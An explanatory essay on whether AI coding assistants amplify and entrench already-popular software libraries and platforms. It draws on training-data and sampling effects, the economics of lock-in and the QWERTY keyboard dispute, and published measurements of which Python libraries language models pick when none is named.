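# Do AI Coding Assistants Entrench Established Libraries and Platforms?

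## How a coding assistant comes to choose a library

AI coding assistants turn a user's ordinary-language description of a program into source code. They use a large language model, which has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text and code. The first widely used assistants completed a few lines at a time inside an editor. Coding agents also edit files, run commands, read the error messages and work through many steps on their own. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) dates the earliest agents to March and April 2024. Anthropic's Claude Code followed in February 2025, OpenAI's Codex that spring and Google's Gemini CLI in June.

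Developers build modern programs largely from code that other people have published. They used to choose this code themselves, guided by habit, colleagues, search engines and sometimes strong opinions. Now a coding assistant often chooses for them. Assistants learn from public code, in which popular tools appear most often, so it is reasonable to suspect that they favour libraries that are already popular.

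The owner of a climbing gym might ask a coding assistant for a web page where members can book a slot and pay, without naming any tools. The page needs libraries, which are reusable code that a program calls to do things like draw a calendar or convert time zones. It probably needs a framework, which is reusable code that a program is built inside; the framework receives each visitor's request and determines which of the gym's own code runs. It also needs platforms, which are hosted services that the page runs on or relies on, such as a cloud provider, a managed database for the bookings and a payment service. Any outside library or service that the page cannot work without is a dependency. The libraries come from a package registry, a public collection such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python, and a single command fetches a library along with every library it depends on, directly or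 indirectly.

The gym owner's booking page relies on perhaps a dozen named products, each picked over rivals, and replacing one later can mean rewriting the code that uses it. An assistant's default choice is the tool it picks when the user names none, and the incumbent is the tool with the largest share of users in its category. Popularity can make the assistant more likely to choose the incumbent by default at several points between the model's training and the moment when the gym owner clicks "accept".

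### Training

A language model learns by predicting each next token, a word or piece of a word, in its training corpus. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the model to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. If 70% of the booking pages in the corpus use one calendar library and 30% use another, a model that predicts well will give the two names probabilities of roughly 70% and 30% when it reaches the line that loads a calendar.

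The training data is an imperfect measure of popularity, though. Old code stays online for years after its authors have moved to other tools, tutorial writers copy one another, and tools that companies use mainly in private code rarely appear in the data. The data also contains little or nothing from after a certain date, called the knowledge cutoff. A model is therefore very unlikely to suggest a library released after the cutoff, however good it is, and the data contains few examples of one released a few months before.

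It is hard to establish how much of an assistant's preference for certain libraries comes from its training data. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) found that eight models heavily favored a few well-known Python libraries. It names the prevalence of those libraries in open repositories as a likely cause but does not test this. Edwin Ong, in *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack*, calls training data the biggest driver, partly because rewording the same requirement left Claude Code's pick unchanged about 76% of the time. (Ong works at Amplifying, a firm that sells such measurements to makers of developer tools.) That result is good evidence that wording matters little, but weaker evidence about the influence of training data, since everything else that could shape the pick also stayed the same across wordings.

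Another influence is post-training, in which a lab trains the model further on worked examples, human judgements and tasks that a computer can mark. Coding tasks suit automatic marking because a test either passes or fails, but someone has to write the tests first, and many already exist for Python. The benchmark that Twist and colleagues used consists of 1,140 Python tasks, and they remark that evaluation sets generally favour popular languages such as Python and Java. A lab that post-trains on a similar mix repeatedly rewards the model for completing tasks in Python with familiar Python libraries. This effect is plausible, but its size has not been measured because the leading labs do not publish their mix.

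### Sampling

At each step the model's output is a list of probabilities, one for every possible next token, and the software around the model draws one token from that list. Before the draw it can reshape the list with a setting called temperature, written T. The adjusted probability of option i is

p_i^(1/T) / (p_1^(1/T) + p_2^(1/T) + …)

Sampling at temperature T raises every probability to the power 1/T, then rescales them to add up to one. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 the power is 2, so a 70/30 preference becomes 0.49 against 0.09, or about 84/16 after rescaling. At T = 0.7 the result is about 77/23, and as T approaches zero the favourite's share approaches 100%. The gym owner, who sees one draw, would never notice. But over a million such requests at T = 0.5, a library with 70% of the corpus would end up in about 84% of the new projects.

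This arithmetic is exact for a single token but only approximate for a choice of library. The choice may have been settled several sentences earlier, by a plan or a programming language, and several different openings can lead to the same library. Lowering the temperature favors the most likely openings, so its effect on the choice of library depends on how many openings lead to each one. It can even reverse which library is chosen most often. For example, if one opening with probability 40% leads to library A and three openings with probability 20% each lead to library B, then B is the majority choice at 60%. At T = 0.5, the probabilities are squared and rescaled, giving 0.16 for A and three times 0.04 for B before rescaling, so A is chosen 57% of the time.

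There is some sign of temperature's effect in practice. Twist and colleagues asked models a hundred times to start the same project. The four open models, with default temperatures of 0.6 to 0.7, kept choosing the same core libraries, while the four closed models, with a default of 1.0, varied more. The two groups also differed in size and training, so temperature may account for only part of the gap.

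### Standing instructions

A coding agent always adds instructions, descriptions of the tools it can call and facts about the computer it is running on to the user's request before sending it to the model. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) captured this material by running 1,886 releases of five agents, each in a fresh environment, and intercepting the first request to the main model. In the latest releases, those requests ran from about 29,000 to about 125,000 characters, and the user's prompt made up less than 0.1% of them. The share was this low partly because the test prompt was only 21 characters long, but a prompt a hundred times longer would still be less than a tenth of the total. The added material changes in bursts, with 29% of releases altering it from the previous one. Users generally do not see the assembled text.

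Most of an agent's system prompt covers how to communicate, edit code and call tools, but some prompts also name preferred libraries. Ong found no framework preferences in the prompts of Claude Code and Codex. The developer Simon Willison examined Gemini CLI's prompt at its launch in June 2025 and found a list introduced by the words "When key technologies aren't specified prefer the following". For the visible part of a website, the list gave React, a library for building interfaces, with Bootstrap's ready-made styles. It gave the frameworks Express or FastAPI for the server side, and Next.js, a framework built on React, for both together. Such a list can determine the choice for every user who expresses no preference.

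Model makers also publish advice that developers copy into their own instructions. OpenAI's guide to designing web pages with GPT-5.4 recommends React and the styling framework Tailwind, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI veröffentlicht Prompting-Tipps für Frontend-Designer mit GPT-5.4*. Some instructions also prevent the assistant from asking which library to use. The agent prompt in *VISTA* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build whole web applications, requires the agent to choose any unspecified framework, library or database "silently" and counts any run that ends in a question as a failure. In many automated set-ups, the agent must also choose without asking, because nobody is there to answer.

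The computer on which the assistant works also matters. Codex works in a cloud sandbox, an isolated computer that, according to Ong, has certain languages and tools preinstalled and no network access while the agent's code runs. Using a preinstalled library avoids the risk of a failed installation. Ong thinks this nudges the agent toward such libraries but has not isolated the effect.

### Code that is already there

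The gym owner started with an empty folder, but most professional work adds to existing code, where the evidence is much firmer. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked four agents to add a feature to a small web application. The feature could take either of two equally correct forms, for example an identifier stored as a number or as text. With all comparable code removed, all four agents favoured the same form in each of six such pairs. When every existing file used the opposite form, the agents abandoned their default in 359 of 360 trials.

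These trials are limited evidence about libraries. The task description asked the agents to follow the conventions of the existing code, which accounts for part of the near-perfect score, and the pairs differed in style and structure, not in choice of package. Still, Claude Code's standing prompt, as Ong quotes it, includes a similar instruction that covers libraries: "Mimic code style, use existing libraries and utilities, and follow existing patterns." In an empty project, the model uses its own defaults. If agents treat libraries as they treat style, a default picked on the first day becomes the precedent for all later work, including work by other agents with other defaults.

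People can change an assistant's choice with written instructions. In a test where all the existing code used a different form, two agents produced working code in the desired form in 59 of 60 trials when given a written rule, 38 of 60 when given only a code example, and none when given no guidance. OpenAI's *Prompt guidance* for its GPT-6.2 models advises developers to describe their project's conventions. A team can get an assistant to use an unusual library with a one-sentence instruction, provided that someone on the team knows the library and writes the instruction.

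An agent can also search the web before it chooses. The search may find tools newer than the agent's knowledge cutoff, or it may only add the search engine's bias toward well-known pages.

### What users leave to the assistant

How much an assistant's choice of library matters depends on how much code assistants write. The toolmaker JetBrains surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers in May to July 2026 for *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026). On average, respondents attributed about 47% of their previous month's work code entirely to agents, 38% to themselves with some AI help and 27% to themselves alone. (The shares exceed 100% because people answered in bands.) About 22% of developers had agents write more than four fifths of their code. The average share written entirely by agents was highest, at 54% to 55%, among people who work mainly in Go, JavaScript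 or TypeScript. These figures rely on developers' recollections, though JetBrains weighted them to match the world's developers. Daily use of agents at work has grown quickly, from 14% of respondents in the 2025 survey to 37% in a smaller one in April 2026, according to Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026).

None of these surveys measures how often users leave the library unnamed. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closest. It used a model to attribute each meaningful decision in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, from October 2025 to April 2026, to either the person or Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of the execution decisions, which include "what language to write in". Choosing a library could count as either, but if choosing a programming language counts as execution,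 many library choices presumably do too. The analysis covers only sessions with a person present, so it leaves out automated runs, in which nobody could have objected to Claude's choices.

Experienced users may make more of these choices themselves. Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, studied the 2025 writings of four prominent early adopters, all of whom left decisions about the technology stack to humans. In August and September 2026, the same researchers surveyed 171 agent users about who should do each of 19 kinds of work. The list did not include choosing a library, but 61% would give setup and configuration mainly or wholly to the agent once a person had chosen the tools, and 84% would give it throwaway prototypes. Anyone who keeps such a prototype also keeps the libraries the agent picked. By contrast, services such as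 v0, Bolt.new and Lovable, which turn a description into a running web application, are aimed at people who have no view on libraries.

The user's approval is the last check on the assistant's choice. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, a sample it does not present as representative. About 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, and half sometimes accepted code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. But 54% had stepped in because an agent chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Users are unlikely to object to a popular library, since it works and they have heard of it, and would probably question an obscure one more.

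### Reflecting, amplifying, entrenching

Popularity could therefore shape an assistant's choice in three ways. In the earlier example, 70% of developers would choose the library unaided. If assistants choose it in 70% of cases, they reflect its popularity and leave the market as it would have been without them. If they choose it in 84% of cases, they amplify its popularity. The third possibility is that, when a better rival appears, assistants make switching to it slower or costlier than it would otherwise have been.

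Even assistants that choose libraries in exact proportion to their current use could slow a shift to new ones, because the assistants' knowledge stops at the training cutoff. But assistants could make an established library easier to replace, even while strongly favouring it, if they make it easier to rewrite old code for a new one.

Amplification could also compound, because the code that assistants write becomes training data for later models. Ong describes this loop but says nobody at Amplifying has measured it from end to end. The sampling formula gives a rough worst case. A model trained only on its predecessor's 84/16 output and sampled at the same temperature would produce a split of about 97/3, and its own successor would almost never choose the smaller library. Real training data also includes older code, human-written code and enthusiastic posts about new tools, which weaken this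 effect by an amount that would have to be measured.

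## The economics of lock-in, and the dispute over the typewriter keyboard

Popular tools become assistants' defaults, and those defaults make the tools more popular. This loop is a new case of what economists call increasing returns to adoption, in which a technology becomes more worth choosing as more people choose it. Economists have studied the effect since the 1980s and have argued, at times bitterly, about whether it leaves people stuck with bad technology. The most famous example in that dispute is the layout of the typewriter keyboard.

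Network effects are a common source of increasing returns. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) describes a direct form, in which each user gains because others have joined, as with telephones. It also describes an indirect form, in which more users bring better complements, as when a popular computer attracts more software. Software libraries mostly show the indirect form. A widely used library has more tutorials, more add-ons and more developers who already know it, and its users have found more of its faults. Coding assistants may add to this advantage, because models have more examples of a popular library to learn from and may therefore use it more reliably.

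### Arthur's two technologies

The economist W. Brian Arthur, then at Stanford, built the standard model of how this can tip a market. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, gave the first version, and the one that economists usually cite followed in 1989. Two technologies, A and B, compete for people who arrive one at a time. Half of them lean toward A and half toward B, and they arrive in random order. Each newcomer picks whichever technology pays more at that moment and then keeps it. With illustrative numbers, the payoffs are:

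| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| A-leaner | 10 + 0.1 × users of A | 8 + 0.1 × users of B |
| B-leaner | 8 + 0.1 × users of A | 10 + 0.1 × users of B |

At first, newcomers all follow their own taste. A B-leaner chooses A only when 8 + 0.1 × (users of A) is more than 10 + 0.1 × (users of B), which happens when A leads by more than 2 ÷ 0.1, or 20 users. A-leaners already choose A, so from then on every newcomer does, and the lead keeps growing. The same happens in reverse if B gets more than 20 ahead. The critical margin is the strength of people's tastes divided by the benefit that each existing user adds, so doubling that benefit to 0.2 halves the margin to 10. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a restatement of the 1989 version, derives the margin for any set of payoffs.

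Until the market tips, the lead goes up or down by one with each arrival, like a gambler's winnings on a series of coin tosses. The lead is certain to cross one of the two limits eventually. This takes a little over 400 arrivals on average with the numbers above, and a little over 100 with the doubled benefit. With the original benefit, an early lead of ten users gives A about a 75% chance of taking the whole market, although nobody's tastes have changed and the two groups are the same size. Without any network benefit, A-leaners would keep choosing A and B-leaners B, and the market would settle near an even split.

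Arthur drew four conclusions about markets with increasing returns. The winner need not be the better technology. An observer who knows everyone's tastes still cannot predict which technology will win. Small early accidents do not average out. Modest policy cannot undo the result. Once A has gained another thousand users in the example, someone who leans toward B would need an inducement of about 100, on a basic payoff of 10, to choose B. Using road and rail as an example, Arthur warned that a small subsidy does not revive the loser, while a large one can drive out the winner.

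The model is deliberately simple, and some of its assumptions fit software better than others. Arthur assumed that nobody owns the technologies, which is roughly true of open-source libraries but false of cloud platforms. He also assumed that adopters never reconsider their choice, whereas developers do replace libraries. Finally, he assumed that returns rise linearly without limit. He pointed out that both technologies can survive if the gains from popularity run out. For many libraries the gains seem likely to run out, since the thousandth user may find a serious bug but the millionth probably finds very little.

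### Inertia and switching costs

Arthur's newcomers have nothing to give up. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner asked in 1985 what happens when people who already share a standard could move together to a better one. Suppose two companies exchange code. If both stay with the old framework, each gets 5. If both move to a new one, each gets 7, and if only one moves, each gets 3. When both know these payoffs and one decides before the other, the first company moves because it knows the second will follow to get 7 instead of 3. But the first company may not know whether its partner likes the new framework. It then moves only if it thinks the probability p of being followed is above one half, since only then does 7p + 3(1 − p) exceed 5. As a result, both companies may stay with the old framework even when both would prefer to move together.

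Economists call it excess inertia when users stay with an old framework even though they would be better off overall if everyone switched. Klemperer notes that theory also allows the opposite, excess momentum. Users who would rather have kept the old framework follow the others because staying behind alone is worse, and they lose more than everyone else gains. A coding assistant could plausibly push in either direction. If a lab changes its model's default framework, thousands of new projects change together and no developer has to go first. If the default doesn't change, a developer who wants to switch has to overrule the assistant as well as persuade colleagues.

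A switching cost is the cost to a user of moving from one technology to another, regardless of what other users do. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, trace it to a buyer's wish for a series of purchases to work together. Network effects arise when buyers want their purchases to work with other people's. When people choose in sequence, the early choices create what Farrell and Klemperer call "collective switching costs" for those who choose later. The gym owner's booking page has an individual switching cost. If a rival payment service would save $50 a month and rewriting the page to use it costs $3,000, the move takes five years to pay for itself, and the owner sensibly stays. If a coding agent can do the rewrite for $300, the move pays for itself in six months.

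High switching costs affect prices as well as choices. Sellers tend to offer bargains to win customers and charge more once those customers are tied in. Farrell and Klemperer find that competition for new customers can in principle make up for the higher prices later, but more often it does not, and that switching costs probably raise prices on balance. They also find that switching costs hinder large entrants, which must win over an incumbent's existing customers, but help small ones. An incumbent that charges everyone the same price is reluctant to cut it, because it would lose income from customers who are staying anyway, so a rival can attract people who are choosing for the first time.

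A young library or platform would normally find those first-time users in new projects. Assistants are also least constrained there, because there is no existing code to imitate. An assistant that defaults to the incumbent's product in new projects could therefore close off a newcomer's easiest way into the market, even if it did nothing to make existing users stay.

### The case against QWERTY

Standard typewriter and computer keyboards in English-speaking countries have a top row of letters that begins QWERTY. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, used the keyboard's history to argue that chance events can leave an industry with a poor standard. His article made the keyboard the usual example of path dependence, in which remote and partly accidental events have a lasting influence on an outcome.

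Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a patent on a typewriter in 1867. Its letters sat on metal bars that swung up to strike the paper from below, and bars struck in quick succession tended to clash and jam. Sholes rearranged an alphabetical keyboard by trial and error to reduce the clashes, and Remington, the arms maker, took over manufacture in 1873. Sales were poor, and David estimates that the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Rival designs had no bars to jam, and some used the Ideal keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that could spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of those rival machines began to offer QWERTY too.

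David attributed this to touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and whose pioneers learned on Remington's keyboard. Offices now gained by buying typewriters whose layout typists knew, and typists gained by learning the layout that offices had. The cost of the whole system also fell as one layout spread. Typists were hard to retrain, while manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, so they adapted their machines to the typists. Every choice of QWERTY made the next one more likely. David compared the process to drawing a coloured ball from an urn, then putting it back with another of the same colour. In the version with strong enough increasing returns, one colour eventually takes over, though nobody can tell beforehand which.

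This would matter little if the layouts were equally good, but David argued that the keyboard August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in the 1930s was better than QWERTY. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retrained typists became fast enough to repay the cost of their training within ten days of full-time work. He concluded that competition had produced "standardization on the wrong system".

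### The reply

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, two economists who doubted that markets make such mistakes, concluded in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that QWERTY "is about as good a design as any alternative". They based this on the typing experiments and the history of competing keyboards. Their popular account in Reason, *Typing Errors* (1996), describes how they looked for the Navy study at the Library of Congress, the National Archives and several other libraries before finding a copy at Dvorak International.

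The Navy study retrained 14 typists on Dvorak keyboards, and after 83 hours their average speed had risen from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%. Another 18 typists, who started at 29 words a minute, received further training on QWERTY and gained 28%. The Navy did not report how it chose either group. It also scored them differently, using the first and last tests for the Dvorak group but averages of the first four and last four tests for the QWERTY group. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that the averaging at the start alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Doubling that gain to 56% would still leave it below 75%, so the scoring does not explain the entire difference. The unexplained selection of typists is a more serious problem, as is Dvorak's role. He held the patent, was the Navy's leading expert on time and motion, and, according to a later investigator, ran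 the experiment himself.

That investigator was Earle Strong of Pennsylvania State University, who tested the keyboards for the US government's General Services Administration in the 1950s. Ten government typists retrained on Dvorak for four hours a day and needed well over 25 days to get back to their old speed. They then continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of matched skill, who improved faster. Strong advised the government to keep QWERTY. His study had the better controls, but it was small. It also bears mainly on whether an office should retrain the typists it already employs, and is weaker evidence on which layout beginners should have learned in 1890.

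Two later studies lie between the extremes. At Western Electric in 1973, six typists were 2.6% faster on Dvorak after 104 hours of training than they had been on QWERTY. At Oregon State University in 1978, typists reached at most 97.6% of their old speed after 100 hours. Neither study gave a comparison group extra practice on QWERTY, which would also have increased typing speed. Even if the whole 2.6% gain came from Dvorak, someone who types for 1,500 hours a year would save about 39 hours a year and need more than two and a half years to recover the training time, far longer than ten days. A typist could reasonably decline to switch even though the new layout was slightly better.

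Liebowitz and Margolis also disputed the story of how QWERTY won. Newspapers of 1888 and 1889 reported many typing contests, and typists on non-QWERTY machines did well in some of them. Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, a rival machine with a different layout. Customers had working alternatives to QWERTY. This evidence makes it harder to attribute QWERTY's victory to one lucky contest, but it does not test David's main mechanism, which concerned the supply of trained typists.

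David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, answered the sceptics mainly on method, not typing speeds. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey had asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not found it profitable to adopt a better keyboard. David called this reasoning circular because it treats the absence of a profitable private fix as proof that nothing is wrong, when the theory is about situations in which no single company profits from fixing a shared problem. He also objected that critics demanded he measure the loss from QWERTY against an ideal outcome but had not themselves shown that the actual outcome was close to ideal. David argued that a case of path dependence needs evidence that several stable outcomes were possible and that the people whose choices selected one were not aiming at that result. A case of market failure must also show that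 the same feedback stopped prices from steering people to the better outcome. These points are logically fair, but they do not fix the flaws in the Navy study.

In 2009 Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan ran laboratory markets to see whether participants would get stuck with an inferior product. According to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), they found no case in which this happened. That is evidence against the strongest version of the theory, though a laboratory session can't reproduce a typist's years of training. Klemperer takes a middle position. Whether or not Dvorak is better, there was clearly a chance in the 1800s that someone would later design a better keyboard, and early typists had little apparent reason to wait for it. Their preferences therefore probably counted for more than those of the millions who followed, which Klemperer calls "excess early power". Sellers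 of a technology that will be better later can offset this power with low early prices, but Klemperer thinks such technologies more commonly struggle.

The business historians Galbraith and Kay (2025) challenge the idea that QWERTY was an accident. In *Hidden in plain sight: QWERTY, the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, they argue that Sholes arranged the letters so that those next to each other in English words were rarely on neighbouring bars. Typing the 145,000 words of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi* would use neighbouring bars in immediate succession 146 times with the 1873 layout, compared with 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout in the same machine. QWERTY was thus an excellent design for the typewriters of the 1870s. However, David had already granted that it addressed the jamming problem. He objected that the industry standardised on it in the 1890s, just as engineers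 were making jamming avoidable by other means.

QWERTY is a strong example of persistence. The layout has long outlived the swinging typebars that gave rise to it, and few computer users switch to another, though they need only change a setting. The evidence that this persistence does harm is weak, because nobody has shown convincingly that another layout is much better.

### Three degrees of path dependence

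*Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, a 1995 article by Liebowitz and Margolis, separates three claims that they thought other economists had confused. The weakest, first-degree path dependence, is that an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm, as when one of two equally good calendar libraries gets ahead by chance and everyone is content with it. In second-degree path dependence, the chosen library turns out to be worse than its rival, but nobody could have known this at the time, so the mistake was unavoidable. Third-degree path dependence is the claim that people could have known and had a feasible way to reach the better result, or have one now, but did not take it. They call such an error "remediable" and argue that only this last claim conflicts with standard economics.

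The test is demanding because it includes the cost of moving from the worse technology to the better one and the cost of organising a joint move. If replacing a library would cost more than the replacement would return, keeping it is not an error by this test, however much developers dislike it.

Liebowitz and Margolis also doubted that remediable errors last, because someone can usually profit by correcting them. In an example they took from Arthur, the first user gets 10 from technology A and 4 from technology B, but B becomes better once enough people use it. They treated the two technologies as sites for a town, where each new firm makes the place more useful to the others. If 100 firms will eventually come, the owner of site A could profitably spend up to 1,450 on attracting the early ones. The owner of site B could spend up to 2,090, and so could outbid A's owner even though A looks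 better at first.

Their historical example was home video. Sony started selling its Betamax recorder in 1975 and had the market nearly to itself until RCA brought the rival VHS format to American shops two years later. VHS used a larger cassette, so it could record for longer, and it outsold Betamax within months despite Sony's head start.

A better technology can escape lock-in this way only if it has an owner who can recover an early subsidy later. Cloud providers and payment services can do this, and can offer free credit to win new customers. A developer who gives away a better calendar library cannot, because its success would bring no income to repay the subsidy. Klemperer similarly observes that outcomes tend to favor a product whose single owner can market it strategically, such as Microsoft's, over an open one, such as Linux. The optimistic argument is therefore stronger for platforms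 than for open-source libraries, although some companies pay to develop and promote open libraries that help sell their other products.

### Three tests for coding assistants

The keyboard dispute went on for so long partly because its participants were answering different questions. For coding assistants it helps to keep three questions apart:

1. Does the assistant change what people end up using?
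2. Does the choice persist when changing it would pay?
3. Is the result worse than an alternative that was actually available?

To tell whether an assistant changes which libraries and platforms people choose, we need to know what the same people would have chosen without it. Current market share is a poor substitute for this. Suppose an incumbent is used in 70% of existing projects, but only 40% of developers starting a project today would choose it unaided. An assistant that picks it 70% of the time would then change developers' choices a great deal, even though it matches the market.

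Evidence of persistence has to come from people who don't switch even though they would gain from it after paying the cost. The gym owner who declines to spend $3,000 to save $50 a month does not qualify. Because the calculation includes the cost of switching, the answer can change even if the libraries don't, for instance when agents make rewriting cheaper.

To show that lock-in does harm, one must compare the established library with a specific alternative that does the same job, on the same tasks. Unlike a keyboard, a library is now used partly by the assistant. A new library may work better for a skilled programmer but worse for a model that has seen few examples of it. A team that writes most of its code with agents may then be right to choose the older library today, even though the newer one would be the better choice if the training data contained more examples of it. Liebowitz and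 Margolis would call this harm only if someone could feasibly supply those examples, or give the model the documentation, and the benefit outweighed the cost.

### An illustration of shares over model generations

Arthur's newcomers respond to how many users a technology has, but they do not hand their choice to a model that learned from earlier choices. The following sketch adds that step. It is an invented illustration, not a published result, and nobody has measured its numbers. There are two tools, an incumbent and a challenger, and a series of model generations, each of which learns only from the choices made during the one before. The incumbent's share of choices, s, changes from one generation to the next according to

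new s = (1 − d)·u + d·s^g / (s^g + (1 − s)^g)

Here d is the share of choices people leave to assistants, u is the incumbent's share of the choices people make unaided, and g measures how much assistants increase a majority's share. When g = 1, they copy the shares in their training data, and when g = 2, they turn 70% into about 84%, as sampling at a temperature of 0.5 does. Suppose the incumbent starts with 70% and a better challenger has appeared, so only 40% of people would now choose the incumbent unaided.

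| Start | g | d | After 1 generation | After 3 generations | Where it settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 0.5 | 55% | 44% | 40% |
| 70% | 1 | 0.8 | 64% | 55% | 40% |
| 70% | 2 | 0.5 | 62% | 51% | 25% |
| 70% | 2 | 0.8 | 76% | 84% | 86% |
| 50% | 2 | 0.8 | 48% | 40% | 9% |

If assistants only copy, they delay the change but do not prevent it. The gap between the incumbent's share and 40% is multiplied by d each generation, so with d = 0.8 it takes about three generations to halve. That delay could still put the maker of the better tool out of business.

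Sharpening has less obvious effects. If assistants make half of all choices, the incumbent's share settles at 25%, well below the 40% it would have if people made every choice themselves. Unaided users pull its share below half, and the assistants then exaggerate the challenger's majority. The assistants end up choosing the incumbent 10% of the time and people choose it 40% of the time, which averages to 25%. If assistants make 80% of the choices, too few people choose for themselves to bring the incumbent below half. The assistants then choose it about 97% of the time, and its share settles at about 86%.

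Only the starting point differs between the last two rows. An incumbent that starts at 50% falls to about 9%, and the dividing line between the two outcomes is a starting share of roughly 53%. This is path dependence in Arthur's sense, since early popularity rather than tastes decides the outcome. For an incumbent starting at 70%, the outcome flips when d passes about two thirds.

No one knows which side of that line developers are on. The JetBrains survey found that agents wrote 47% of respondents' code entirely by themselves, but that figure measures code, not choices between libraries. A developer may choose the framework and delegate everything else, or write most of the code by hand around a database that an agent picked.

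Several simplifications affect the result. Real training data includes years of old code, which slows movement in both directions. People's unaided tastes would probably shift as they got used to whatever the assistants gave them, which would raise u for a tool that assistants favour. A written instruction or a web search can override the default, which lowers the effective d. And g need not be a single number, since one model may match market shares for web frameworks but heavily exaggerate them for payment services. Still, g is the easiest of these quantities to measure. A researcher can ask a model many times for the same kind of program without naming a tool, then compare the model's picks with each tool's share of recent projects.

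## Which Python libraries models choose when none is named

Twist and colleagues did the first half of that comparison. They asked eight models for Python programs without naming a library and counted what each model imported, but had no figures for what developers would have chosen for the same programs. The models were GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku from Anthropic, and four open models from Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The study appeared in July 2026, but its newest model dates from November 2024. The models received each request with no system prompt or existing code, so the results show what the models choose by themselves, not what a full coding agent would choose.

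### Small programs

The first test used BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks that each come with a correct reference solution. Twist and colleagues kept the 525 tasks whose descriptions did not mention any library used in the reference solution. Each model answered every task three times, with the instruction "Choose, import and use at least one external library," meaning one that does not come with Python. One task asks for a list of random integers for each of several letters, and the mean of each list. Python can do this without an external library, but the instruction encourages a model to import NumPy, a library for fast arithmetic.

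All eight models used NumPy, pandas (for tables of data) and Matplotlib (for charts) most often. Each model used only 32 to 39 distinct libraries over the 525 tasks, although more than 7,000 Python libraries passed 100,000 downloads in July 2025. Twist and colleagues interpret this as a lack of diversity, but the reference solutions to the same tasks use a similar number, 34.

How often each library appears is more informative. The averages below come from Twist and colleagues' counts for each model.

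| Library | Tasks whose reference solution uses it | Tasks where a model used it, average of eight | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| NumPy | 220 | 293 | 206–371 |
| pandas | 232 | 240 | 210–259 |
| Matplotlib | 216 | 267 | 251–279 |
| scikit-learn | 98 | 88 | 81–95 |
| SciPy | 62 | 47 | 29–64 |
| seaborn | 43 | 34 | 19–57 |

The models used NumPy a third more often than the reference solutions and Matplotlib almost a quarter more often, but they used the more specialised SciPy and seaborn less. A task counts as using a library if any of a model's three answers imports it. This inflates the models' totals, so the true shortfall for SciPy and seaborn is probably larger. If the reference solutions fairly represent what developers would write, the models amplify developers' existing preferences, though unevenly. They used pandas, the most common library in the reference solutions,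 only about 4% more often.

In the study, models used NumPy in 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution does without it. Individual models did so in between 76 tasks (25%, DeepSeek's model) and 165 tasks (54%, Claude 3.5 Haiku), so the 192 must combine the answers of several models. An answer that differs from the reference solution can still be good, but importing NumPy to average a few numbers adds a large dependency for little benefit.

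Twist and colleagues tested whether their instruction had produced the result by trying three milder wordings on GPT-4o-mini and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-Coder. When the prompt made the external library optional or didn't mention it, the same libraries remained the most common, and some appeared even more often. The models used external libraries less only when told to stay within Python's standard library unless strictly necessary, and the ones they still used came from the same familiar set. The original instruction therefore doesn't explain the choice of libraries, at least for these two models.

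Polars, a library from 2020, does much the same job as pandas, which dates from 2010. Across some 12,600 answers from all the models combined, pandas appeared in 58% of the tasks and Polars in none. Some developers were certainly using Polars by 2024, so a share of zero can't reflect actual practice. The oldest model had little chance to learn about Polars because its training data ended in September 2021, but the data for the two Claude models ran to July 2024. The tasks may also favour pandas, because a description can point to a library without naming it.

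### New projects

The second test was closer to the gym owner's situation. Twist and colleagues asked each model 100 times to write the initial Python code for a database project, a neural network, a distributed computing project (which spreads work over several computers), a web scraper and a web server. For databases, every model used SQLAlchemy in 99% or 100% of its answers. For scraping, every answer from every model used Requests and BeautifulSoup.

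For the web server, the models used Flask (released in 2010) in 88% of answers on average and FastAPI (2018) in 9%. Six of the eight models used Flask at least 98% of the time. Claude 3.5 Haiku used Flask in 69% of its answers and FastAPI in 23%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet used FastAPI more often than Flask, 48% to 39%. The Claude models had the latest knowledge cutoffs, which may have contributed to their use of FastAPI, but Mistral's model had a cutoff only two months earlier and never used it.

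Other averages also combine models that consistently choose different libraries. In distributed computing, Dask appeared in 52% of answers and Ray in 16%, but most of Ray's share came from Qwen-2.5-Coder, which used Ray every time. For neural networks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet always used PyTorch, Mistral's model always used Keras, and three others always used TensorFlow. A developer who repeatedly asked one of these models would see almost no variety, but there would still be some across the market, in proportions that depend on which assistants people use.

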